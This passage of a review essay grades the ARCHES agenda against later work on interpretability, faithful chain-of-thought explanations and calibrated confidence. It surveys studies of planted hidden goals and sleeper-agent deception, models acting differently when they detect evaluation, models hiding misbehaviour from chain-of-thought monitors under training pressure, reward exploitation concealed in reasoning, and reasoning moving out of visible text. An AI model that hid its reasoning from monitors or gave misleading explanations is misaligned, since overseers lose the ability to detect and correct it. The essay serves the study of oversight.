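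They also raise a problem that more computing power would not solve. Two networks can give the same answers by different methods, so the replacement model and the original may each contain circuits that the other lacks. If researchers find no sign of deception in the replacement model, they have learned very little about whether the original is deceptive.

### Checking by intervention

A researcher can test a proposed circuit by changing the original network and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. The standard technique is activation patching. For example, a model might complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". The researcher runs the French prompt again but replaces one component's activations with those from the Italian prompt. If the answer changes to "Rome", that component carries the information about the country. This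 is much better evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the information affects the output.

Researchers can test a whole circuit in two ways. The circuit is necessary if disabling it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is disabled. Few real circuits pass both tests and are small enough to understand. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour. Networks often have several routes to the same result, so a backup route can take over when a researcher disables the main one.

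Even an explanation that survives careful testing may turn out to be incomplete. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. A year later Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one that covered both. The networks were tiny and their mathematical task was precisely defined, which is about as favourable a case as the field has.

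Interventions can also be useful without a full explanation of what a model computes. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. They usually calculate it by running pairs of contrasting prompts through the model and averaging the difference in activations. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved differently when there were signs that it was being evaluated, which made the safety tests harder to interpret. Researchers found a steering vector that suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated, so they could see how it behaved without that awareness.

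This was a leading commercial model at the time, and the intervention had a practical effect relevant to safety. But it did not explain how the model recognised a test. Steering vectors also often stop working on tasks that differ slightly from the examples used to make them, with no sign that they have failed.

### Searching for a planted objective

ARCHES was concerned with developers who do not know that anything is wrong with their system. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Marks and colleagues simulated this situation in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) to have a hidden goal. Teams of researchers who did not know the goal then audited the model to try to find it. The teams used different techniques, which allowed a comparison of how well each one worked.

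With this design, researchers know the correct answer in advance, which is not true of most interpretability research. It is also a more direct test of the ability Direction 1 calls for than reconstruction error or circuit size. But a goal that researchers deliberately train into a model may be easier to find than one that emerges by accident. Auditors can also find a goal by questioning the model or studying its training data, so a successful audit counts towards transparency only if inspecting the model's internals helped.

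A 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, gives reason for caution on this last point. AI agents that carry out such investigations automatically did not clearly do better when given current tools for reading a model's internals than when they could only test its behaviour.

Inspection has worked better where researchers knew what they were looking for. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues showed that a model can have deceptive behaviour that standard tests do not reveal. MacDiarmid and colleagues then detected such behaviour with probes on the model's activations, but researchers had planted it and knew it was there.

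### Training for transparency

Researchers have since tried Critch and Krueger's idea of using measures of transparency as training objectives. In an early attempt in 2022, Elhage and colleagues changed a transformer so that the most active neurons in each layer suppressed the others. More neurons then stood for a single concept, but the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of concepts in their faint activations, which a later step in the network amplified. Much of the mixing had moved to where the measure didn't detect it, as one would expect when a measure becomes a target.

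In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied the constraint to the whole network. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then had very few connections, so the network had little opportunity to spread a concept across many neurons.

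The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. They also passed both causal tests. The models could still do the tasks when everything outside the circuit was disabled, and they did much worse when only the circuit was disabled.

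The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another detects its type. An attention component then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues could explain every connection needed for near-perfect performance on the task.

The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. In Python, one list can contain another, so the model has to output either one closing bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close only one bracket when it needed two. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Transparency in ARCHES was meant to make systems less surprising, and here understanding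 the mechanism revealed a fault before any test had shown it.

These results have major limitations. At a given size, models with fewer nonzero weights are easier to understand but perform worse. A larger model can recover some of the lost ability, but sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also found it difficult to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while leading models have many billions. They fully interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

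A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an explanation a person could understand, far more than in ordinary models. This makes it less likely that the readable circuits were lucky exceptions, but it does not make the models more capable.

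Two approaches might avoid this drawback. One is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with translators between their activations, and study the sparse model instead. Gao and colleagues have only preliminary results for this, and it again raises the question of whether a substitute works in the same way as the original. The other is to make only the attention components sparse. Draye and colleagues did this to an already trained language model in 2026, and its performance stayed close to the original's, but the method simplifies only part of the network.

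Researchers have therefore partly met the request to train for transparency. They have trained networks to be easier to understand, and causal tests show that the readable circuits produce the networks' behaviour. But they have not shown this for a system that anyone would want to deploy, and they have not used the features of explanations that improve people's judgement, which Critch and Krueger proposed to study. Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by circuit size, which they acknowledge is only a stand-in for understanding.

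### Full understanding or useful tools?

The mixed results have divided the field over what it should aim for. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the best-known groups in the field, had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the previous year. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress on tasks that can be studied in today's models, whether or not the best method involves looking inside those models. The hidden-goal audit is one such task.

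Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also helped compare autoencoders with probes. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports the change with the example of Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda described himself as a convert to probes, which he called "really simple, really boring" but effective.

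Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, defends the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that researchers are making plenty of progress towards simpler circuits that faithfully reflect the model, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. Supporters of this approach also argue that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden faults or deception in future systems. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of full understanding, and proposes starting with loose standards for explanations and tightening them as methods improve.

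*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* responds to both positions, arguing that each gets something important right but also misses something. It credits the pragmatic side with tying research to real behaviour and data.

The evidence so far favours the pragmatists on large models, where probes and steering vectors work but the detailed methods are either too resource-intensive or too incomplete. But the ambitious programme is closer to the aim of ARCHES, which was for developers to rule out a danger before release. A probe can find a danger that somebody has thought to look for, but no number of clear results can rule out the dangers that nobody considered. If the pragmatists are right that full understanding is out of reach or will come too late, Direction 1 can still produce useful warnings, but not the assurance it was meant to provide.

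### The grade: partly delivered

Researchers have partly delivered the method half of Direction 1. In small models, especially ones trained to be sparse, they can follow a computation from input to output and confirm their account by intervening on the model. In large models they can detect chosen concepts, extract many features and alter some behaviours, but they cannot yet explain how the model reaches its outputs and show by experiment that the explanation is right.

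The grade is not higher because the claim is that people can find out what a network's decisions depend on, and probes and steering vectors show only part of this. A probe shows that information is present, and a steering vector shows that changing a direction changes the behaviour. Neither shows what else contributed to a decision, and both start from a concept the researcher has chosen. One could still argue for a higher grade, because both methods work on some of the most capable models and steering is itself an experiment on the network.

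A lower grade would be too harsh. Some findings have failed under testing, as the comparison with simple probes shows, but others have passed demanding causal tests, and researchers used the bracket circuit to predict correctly behaviour that nobody had seen. The claim was already partly delivered in 2018, so the grade has not changed, but the research has advanced a great deal since then. Researchers can now account for every connection in a few small circuits of a language model and intervene in the workings of commercial systems.

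The main shortcoming is incomplete coverage. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that a model is safe because an analysis found nothing wrong, since the analysis may have examined only a small part of the computation. They give the hypothetical example of a search for deception that covers only 30% of a model. Real studies are often in a worse position, because nobody knows how to measure the percentage they cover. Different methods also use incompatible measures of success, which makes it hard to tell how fast the field is improving.

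Their survey examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They conclude that much of the field has assumed it does, and that this assumption is largely untested. They recommend combining interpretability with behavioural tests and other safeguards rather than relying on it alone.

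## Grading explanations: do models give their real reasons?

Circuits and probes are tools for specialists, but ARCHES also called for faithful explanations in ordinary language. The image classifier that Critch and Krueger discussed did not provide them. However, its designers, Hendricks and colleagues, had suggested that later models might draw their explanations from deeper in the network, and ARCHES endorsed that aim.

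### Why rewarding persuasion trains deception

Suppose a bank trains a loan system to explain its refusals, using scores that people give the explanations. The system refuses an applicant because of her postcode, although the bank's rules forbid using postcodes. An explanation that mentions the postcode would get a low score, while "your income is too low" would sound reasonable and get a high one. Training reinforces explanations that score well, so over many cases the system learns to cite income, misleading customers without anyone at the bank intending it.

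Training a system to give persuasive explanations does little harm when it decides for good reasons, because the true explanation is usually persuasive too. But when the system has made a mistake, the persuasive explanation differs from the true one, and this is when people most need the truth. The ARCHES warning about persuasive explanations concerns these cases.

ARCHES also suggests that people and an automated dialogue system rate how understandable a system's explanations are. These ratings have the same problem, because a false explanation can be easy to understand.

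### Written reasoning

Critch and Krueger expected developers to add explanations to a system, either through a separate component or by changing what training rewards. Today the main form of explanation is the chain of thought, a series of steps that language models often write out before they answer. But developers trained models to write these steps because it made them better at hard problems.

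Researchers could already get ordinary language models to write out steps by asking. The larger change came when developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train models to reason at length. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 his team got the first results that gave it confidence in scaling up this training. That was three years after ARCHES, which does not discuss the possibility of such training.

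A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Steps written before the answer can therefore affect it, much as notes on paper help a person do long division. This makes them more promising as explanations than a description written after the decision, but they may be incomplete, and the model may have been able to reach the answer without them.

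OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour can work far better than checking only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety and recommends that developers consider how their design decisions might affect it.

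### How to test an explanation

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know what influenced the answer. They cannot read this directly from a large model, so they introduce an influence themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
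3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the explanations in these cases acknowledge the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of acknowledged cases divided by the number of cases in which the hint changed the answer.

In an invented example, a model answers 200 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with one. With the hint, it keeps its original answer to 140 questions, switches to the hinted option on 50 and switches to some other option on 10. Its explanations acknowledge the hint in 20 of the 50 cases, so the faithfulness rate is 20/50, or 40%. The 140 unchanged answers don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

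The 10 other switches show that the model sometimes changes its answer for no clear reason. They are spread over two options, about five each, so perhaps five of the 50 switches to the hinted option were also random. Excluding those five would raise the rate to 20/45, or 44%. A low score can therefore partly reflect random variation in the answers.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 by adding misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

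Another approach is to edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this, also in 2023, by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same despite the edits, the model probably did not rely on the reasoning. The effect of the edits varied a great deal from task to task.

### What the tests found

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful explanations were longer on average than faithful ones, so length was not a sign of faithfulness. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness a little, but the gains soon levelled off.

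Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relationship to size.

Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge had a broader definition of acknowledgement. The judge was another language model, used to assess whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method also accepted any explanation containing certain phrases, which raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. For hints that cited a professor, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. A model can mention the professor and still present its answer as the result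 of its own analysis, so a mention is much weaker evidence than an admission of reliance.

Users may see even less than these figures suggest, because many systems separate the reasoning from the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model had followed a hint, these words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% and in neither in 11.8%. The word lists included common terms such as "source" and "pattern", so some matches may have been unrelated to the hint.

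| Model | Reasoning relies on the hint, according to the judge | Rate when telltale phrases also count | Hint words in the reasoning but not the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |

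The two models with the most faithful reasoning almost never mentioned the hint in their answers, so a customer who sees only the answer would not learn much from them, although a developer who can read the reasoning would. ARCHES said that explanations should inform "human users", and these models do badly by that standard.

Hint tests also cover only influences that someone has thought to plant. They are good at showing that explanations can be unfaithful, but a high score doesn't show that a model reports influences from its training, which may not appear in the prompt.

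### What training does to explanations

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested something close to the ARCHES warning. They penalised a model whenever a second model found signs of misbehaviour in the first one's reasoning. The penalty was meant to suppress the misbehaviour, but the model could instead continue to misbehave while its reasoning showed fewer signs of it.

ARCHES describes people rewarding explanations that convince them, while Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning that looked bad. In both cases the reward depends on how the text looks to an overseer, and changing the text can be easier than changing the behaviour. Critch and Krueger had only an argument for this in 2020, and the experiment supports it. Baker and colleagues also argued that reasoning that isn't fully faithful can still help detect misbehaviour, since a monitor needs only some reliable sign of it.

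Explanations can also fail to give a model's real reasons when nobody trains them directly. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models on three tasks with rewards that conflicted with the instructions. In one, the prompt set a maximum length but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models learned to exceed the limit, but their reasoning still mostly discussed how to stay within it. Across all three tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the answers that exploited the faulty reward.

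The result is worrying because developers cannot write perfect rewards for every complex task, and here an error in the reward was enough to stop the explanation from matching the behaviour. Yan and Hewitt found a partial remedy. They had a language model infer what the training actually rewarded and added this description to the prompts during training. The models then discussed the real reward in their reasoning, and detection improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

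David Krueger, the second author of ARCHES, has worked on another remedy. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, present a method developed with him and Christos Louizos that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

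If a model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe response, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. The model's reasoning removes that whole bit if it always reveals which response will follow, and none of it if the reader still has to guess. The method doesn't need a monitor to approve of the reasoning's content, so it avoids the pressure that Baker and colleagues had applied.

But reasoning can predict an answer without revealing its cause. "So I will choose B" strongly predicts the choice even if a hidden hint led the model to B. Bakker and Anwar have some evidence that their method does more than make reasoning predict the answer. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less useful, and in other models it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. The method is also an attempt at ARCHES's idea of using a measure of transparency as a training objective.

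### Less of the work is visible

Written reasoning is most useful as evidence when the model cannot do the task without it, because the important steps should then be in the text. If the model can do the task without writing out its reasoning, the text may leave out important steps or describe a method the model didn't use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported in December, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had managed only problems that take about six minutes.

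AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider trend. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) had already reported in September safety researchers' concern that Astra reasoned less in visible text. Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that had asked developers to report such changes.

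Ordinary progress seems to be part of the cause. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models which predict text better after their initial training can also do more without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link with text prediction. Developers pursue better prediction because it makes models more capable, so they would have to give up some capability, or find it elsewhere, to preserve this source of evidence.

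Wang and colleagues also studied how well models can control what appears in their reasoning when told to. In March 2026 OpenAI had reported that models were surprisingly bad at this, which was reassuring because it suggested they might also be unable to disguise their reasoning. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control.

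Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are indirect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write useful reasoning when allowed to, and long tasks may continue to require it. But Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Written reasoning could therefore give a developer less evidence about a future, more dangerous system than about a present one, which resembles the failure near prepotence that ARCHES warned about.

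### Putting activations into words

If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers might instead translate the models' internal activations into language. This is close to what Hendricks and colleagues hoped for in 2016. Sparse autoencoders already provide labels for some features, but newer methods produce whole phrases or answer questions.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle is usually a copy of the model under study, trained further. Researchers record activations while the original model processes a text, insert them into the oracle's prompt in place of ordinary words, and add a question in English. Training includes questions about the original model's instructions, such as what tone it should use, and yes-or-no questions about the text. The oracle also practises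 predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded passage. It doesn't see those tokens, so it has to use the activations.

An oracle could give fluent but false answers, so researchers test it on questions with known answers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an oracle identified the language of a text with 92.5% accuracy and distinguished singular from plural with 84.1%. Guessing would have scored 50%, and the oracle had not been trained on either task. This suggests it had learned to read activations more generally.

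But anyone could answer those questions by reading the original text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only where the activations contain something the text doesn't, such as a secret the model learned in training. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) ran this kind of test in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asking oracles to recover a secret word from the activations of models that had learned it but did not reveal it in their outputs. An oracle's stated confidence was useless as a guide to whether its answer was right. Asking the same question 20 times and checking how often the answers agreed worked much better.

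False alarms need a separate check. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* examined altered versions of a model, each associated with a different word, and counted how often a word appeared in descriptions of the wrong version. Most words rarely did, but for one model "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it didn't belong. A researcher who checked only the "book" version would have greatly overrated the method.

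Natural language autoencoders have a built-in test. One part turns an activation into a description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. In an early version by Chalnev, the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the two parts worked together, not that the descriptions were good. A description can identify an activation without revealing what it represents. Simple probes classified the same activations better than the autoencoder did.

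A stricter test uses questions that require an unstated intermediate idea. For instance, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands might first represent France. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses fill-in-the-blank questions of this kind and checks whether a method names the intermediate concept. This is closer to what ARCHES asked for, because it concerns a step in the decision. But, as with a probe, only intervening on the activation would show that the answer depended on the concept.

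*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also found that further training can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts, even when they are present in the activations. If an oracle doesn't mention deception, that is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Researchers have to check an oracle's explanations just as they check the original model's, because the oracle is itself a neural network that was rewarded for its answers in training.

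### Partly met, but getting harder

The request for faithful explanations has been partly met. Researchers now have direct tests of faithfulness, and some models acknowledge a planted influence in most cases where it changes their answer. Young reports that Feng and colleagues found models trained to reason substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. This is an advance on the after-the-fact descriptions of 2016.

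ARCHES asked for explanations that match the decision in each instance. This request is not fully met, because models' explanations don't reliably identify what caused a decision. Even the best model in Young's tests failed to acknowledge about one in ten of the hints that influenced its answers, and a developer reading a single explanation can't reliably tell whether it is one of the failures. Written reasoning is still valuable as a warning system, since a monitor can catch misbehaviour even when the reasoning is incomplete.

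The grade may also fall, because the best results come from models' written reasoning, and OpenAI and AISI either expect that reasoning to become weaker evidence or have found that this is already happening. Descriptions of activations could eventually replace it, but researchers have mostly validated them on single words and simple properties, not on the reasons behind a complex decision.

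## Grading calibrated confidence: do models know when they are wrong?

A stated probability is easier to check than an explanation, because a researcher can compare the model's stated confidence with how often its answers are right, without access to its workings. The method half of Direction 2 counts as delivered if the two roughly match on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question.

### Measuring the match

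The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − success rate|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

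When Bob, the investment seller in ARCHES, gives a promise more than a 95% chance of coming true, it does so only 65% of the time, so he is overconfident by more than 30 percentage points. A seller who promised 65% and succeeded 95% of the time would be underconfident by 30 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) would not distinguish between them, because it ignores the direction of the gap.

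ECE also doesn't measure whether the stated confidence is useful. If the model in the first example had stated 70% confidence in all 200 answers, its ECE would be zero, since 140 of the 200 were right, but a user could no longer tell which answers to check first. ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the answers, which is one reason *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on another measure, the Brier score.

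The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of c, the expected score is:

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is smallest when c equals p, so a model does best by stating its true chance of success. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The second part shrinks as answers become nearly certain to be right or nearly certain to be wrong. A low Brier score can therefore come from accuracy as well as calibration.

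AUROC measures only how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Confidence stated for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
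| 70% for everything | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 60% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |

The model that always states 70% confidence has a perfect ECE but the worst Brier score, and its AUROC shows that its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Getting a number out of a model

Two of the main methods are older than ARCHES, which cites both. Guo and colleagues described temperature scaling in 2017. A classifier gives each option a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before the conversion. If two options score 2 and 0, the first normally gets a probability of 88%, and a temperature of 2 lowers this to 73%. Researchers choose the temperature that works best on a set of questions with known answers. Scaling doesn't change the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same.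 But a single temperature cannot correct a model that is overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

In the same year, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained several networks from different random starting values and averaged their probabilities. If three networks give an option 99%, 95% and 40%, the average is 78%, so disagreement lowers the confidence. The drawback of such an ensemble is that the same network has to be trained several times.

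Language models offer more ways to measure confidence. They calculate a probability for every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question a researcher can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". This works less well for free answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but split the probability between them, so the figure for each depends partly on wording. Companies also often withhold these probabilities from outside users.

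Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence in words, even if the company reveals nothing else, but the reply is just more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models learn to imitate how people express confidence but don't learn whether that confidence is justified. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite Xiong and colleagues, who found that confidence stated in words was often too high but that calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

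In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied two kinds of self-evaluation. In the first, the model judges whether an answer it has proposed is true, and the researcher reads the probability it gives to "true". In the second, before answering, the model estimates whether it knows the answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that they found larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. This was early evidence that language models have usable information about their own reliability.

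A model's confidence can be estimated without asking it for a number, by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the answers can differ. A model that dates an event to 1912 every time has a stable answer, while one that answers 1912, 1907 and 1921 is probably guessing. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such contradictions as a sign that the model has no stable belief. Checking for agreement misses consistent mistakes, because a model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it.

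Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple method on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they did not. The scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to about 14%. GPT-5 could therefore detect many of its errors by comparing two of its own answers.

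### Why preference training harmed calibration

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, rewards the model for predicting text. If the model assigns 90% probability to continuations that occur 80% of the time, lowering that probability improves its score, so training pushes its probabilities towards the real frequencies. Developers then train the model further on people's preferences between answers, which removes the pressure to match those frequencies.

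Suppose the model's evidence favours answer A over answer B by 70% to 30%. In pretraining, its best policy is to give them those probabilities. But if the model is rewarded when people like its answer, and people like correct answers, its best policy is to choose A every time. Training then pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though the evidence still supports only 70%. People also tend to reward a confident tone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this among the causes of overconfidence, since such training can reward confident answers whether or not they are right.

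GPT-4 became the standard example of a model whose calibration got worse during training. OpenAI's 2023 report on the model compared the probabilities it assigned to answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were correct. The two matched well after pretraining and much less well after reinforcement learning.

Part of the miscalibration in preference-trained models came from probabilities that were too extreme. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that the preference-trained models Kadavath and colleagues studied looked miscalibrated only until the researchers adjusted a single temperature. The models still held much of the information about which answers were doubtful.

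Moon also measured the effect in newer models. Some developers publish intermediate versions of their open models, so he could compare the version trained on example answers with the next one, trained on preferences. He tested four related models with three to eight billion weights on 500 multiple-choice questions. Average overconfidence, the probability given to the chosen option minus the success rate, rose by 9.3 percentage points. Successive versions can differ in more than one way, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, the pattern seen in GPT-4 recurs in models that other organisations trained years later. The pattern is not universal, since Moon cites other recent research in which later stages of training made confidence more useful in some cases and less useful in others.

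### Training for calibration directly

If the reward caused the problem, a different reward might solve it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models reason about a question, then give an answer and a confidence. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 at 100% confidence and 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 at 60%. A wrong answer earns −0.36 at 60% confidence and 0 at 0%.

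This seems to offer a way to cheat. A model could deliberately give wrong answers with 0% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. But with a chance p of being right and a stated confidence c, the expected reward works out as:

p² − (c − p)²

The model gets its highest expected score, p², by stating a confidence c equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so honesty and accuracy no longer conflict.

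*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, explains that the method would fail with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, because its penalties have no upper limit. Under that rule, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would learn to prefer the wrong answer.

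Calibration learned this way may not carry over to other subjects. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained an open model with seven billion weights on the Brier part of the reward alone. On general-knowledge questions like those in training, the model's ECE was about 0.16 and its AUROC about 0.83. On school mathematics problems, its ECE doubled to 0.33 and its AUROC fell to 0.67. Its confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but the percentages would often have misled a reader who took them literally. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

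A simpler variant rewards the model for saying "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely harming overall performance, particularly in larger models. This method trains the model to decide whether to answer but doesn't produce a probability, so it falls short of Direction 2. However, declining to answer when unsure is one of the intended uses of confidence reports in ARCHES.

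### Does marking teach models to guess?

By 2025 researchers had methods for reducing overconfidence, but leading models still stated plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributed them partly to pretraining and partly to how the field grades its tests.

A pretrained model will produce some false statements even if every document in its training data is true. Many facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and his co-authors proved, for a simplified setting, that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong.

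The proof assumes that the model is well calibrated, but a calibrated model can still produce errors. If a person's birthday is missing from the data, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365, which accurately reflects the lack of information. It then writes text by picking from those probabilities, so the date it gives is almost always wrong. ARCHES was concerned instead with calibration in what a system reports about its answer. A model that replies "I don't know" no longer matches the text it learned from, but it gives the user a correct account of its knowledge.

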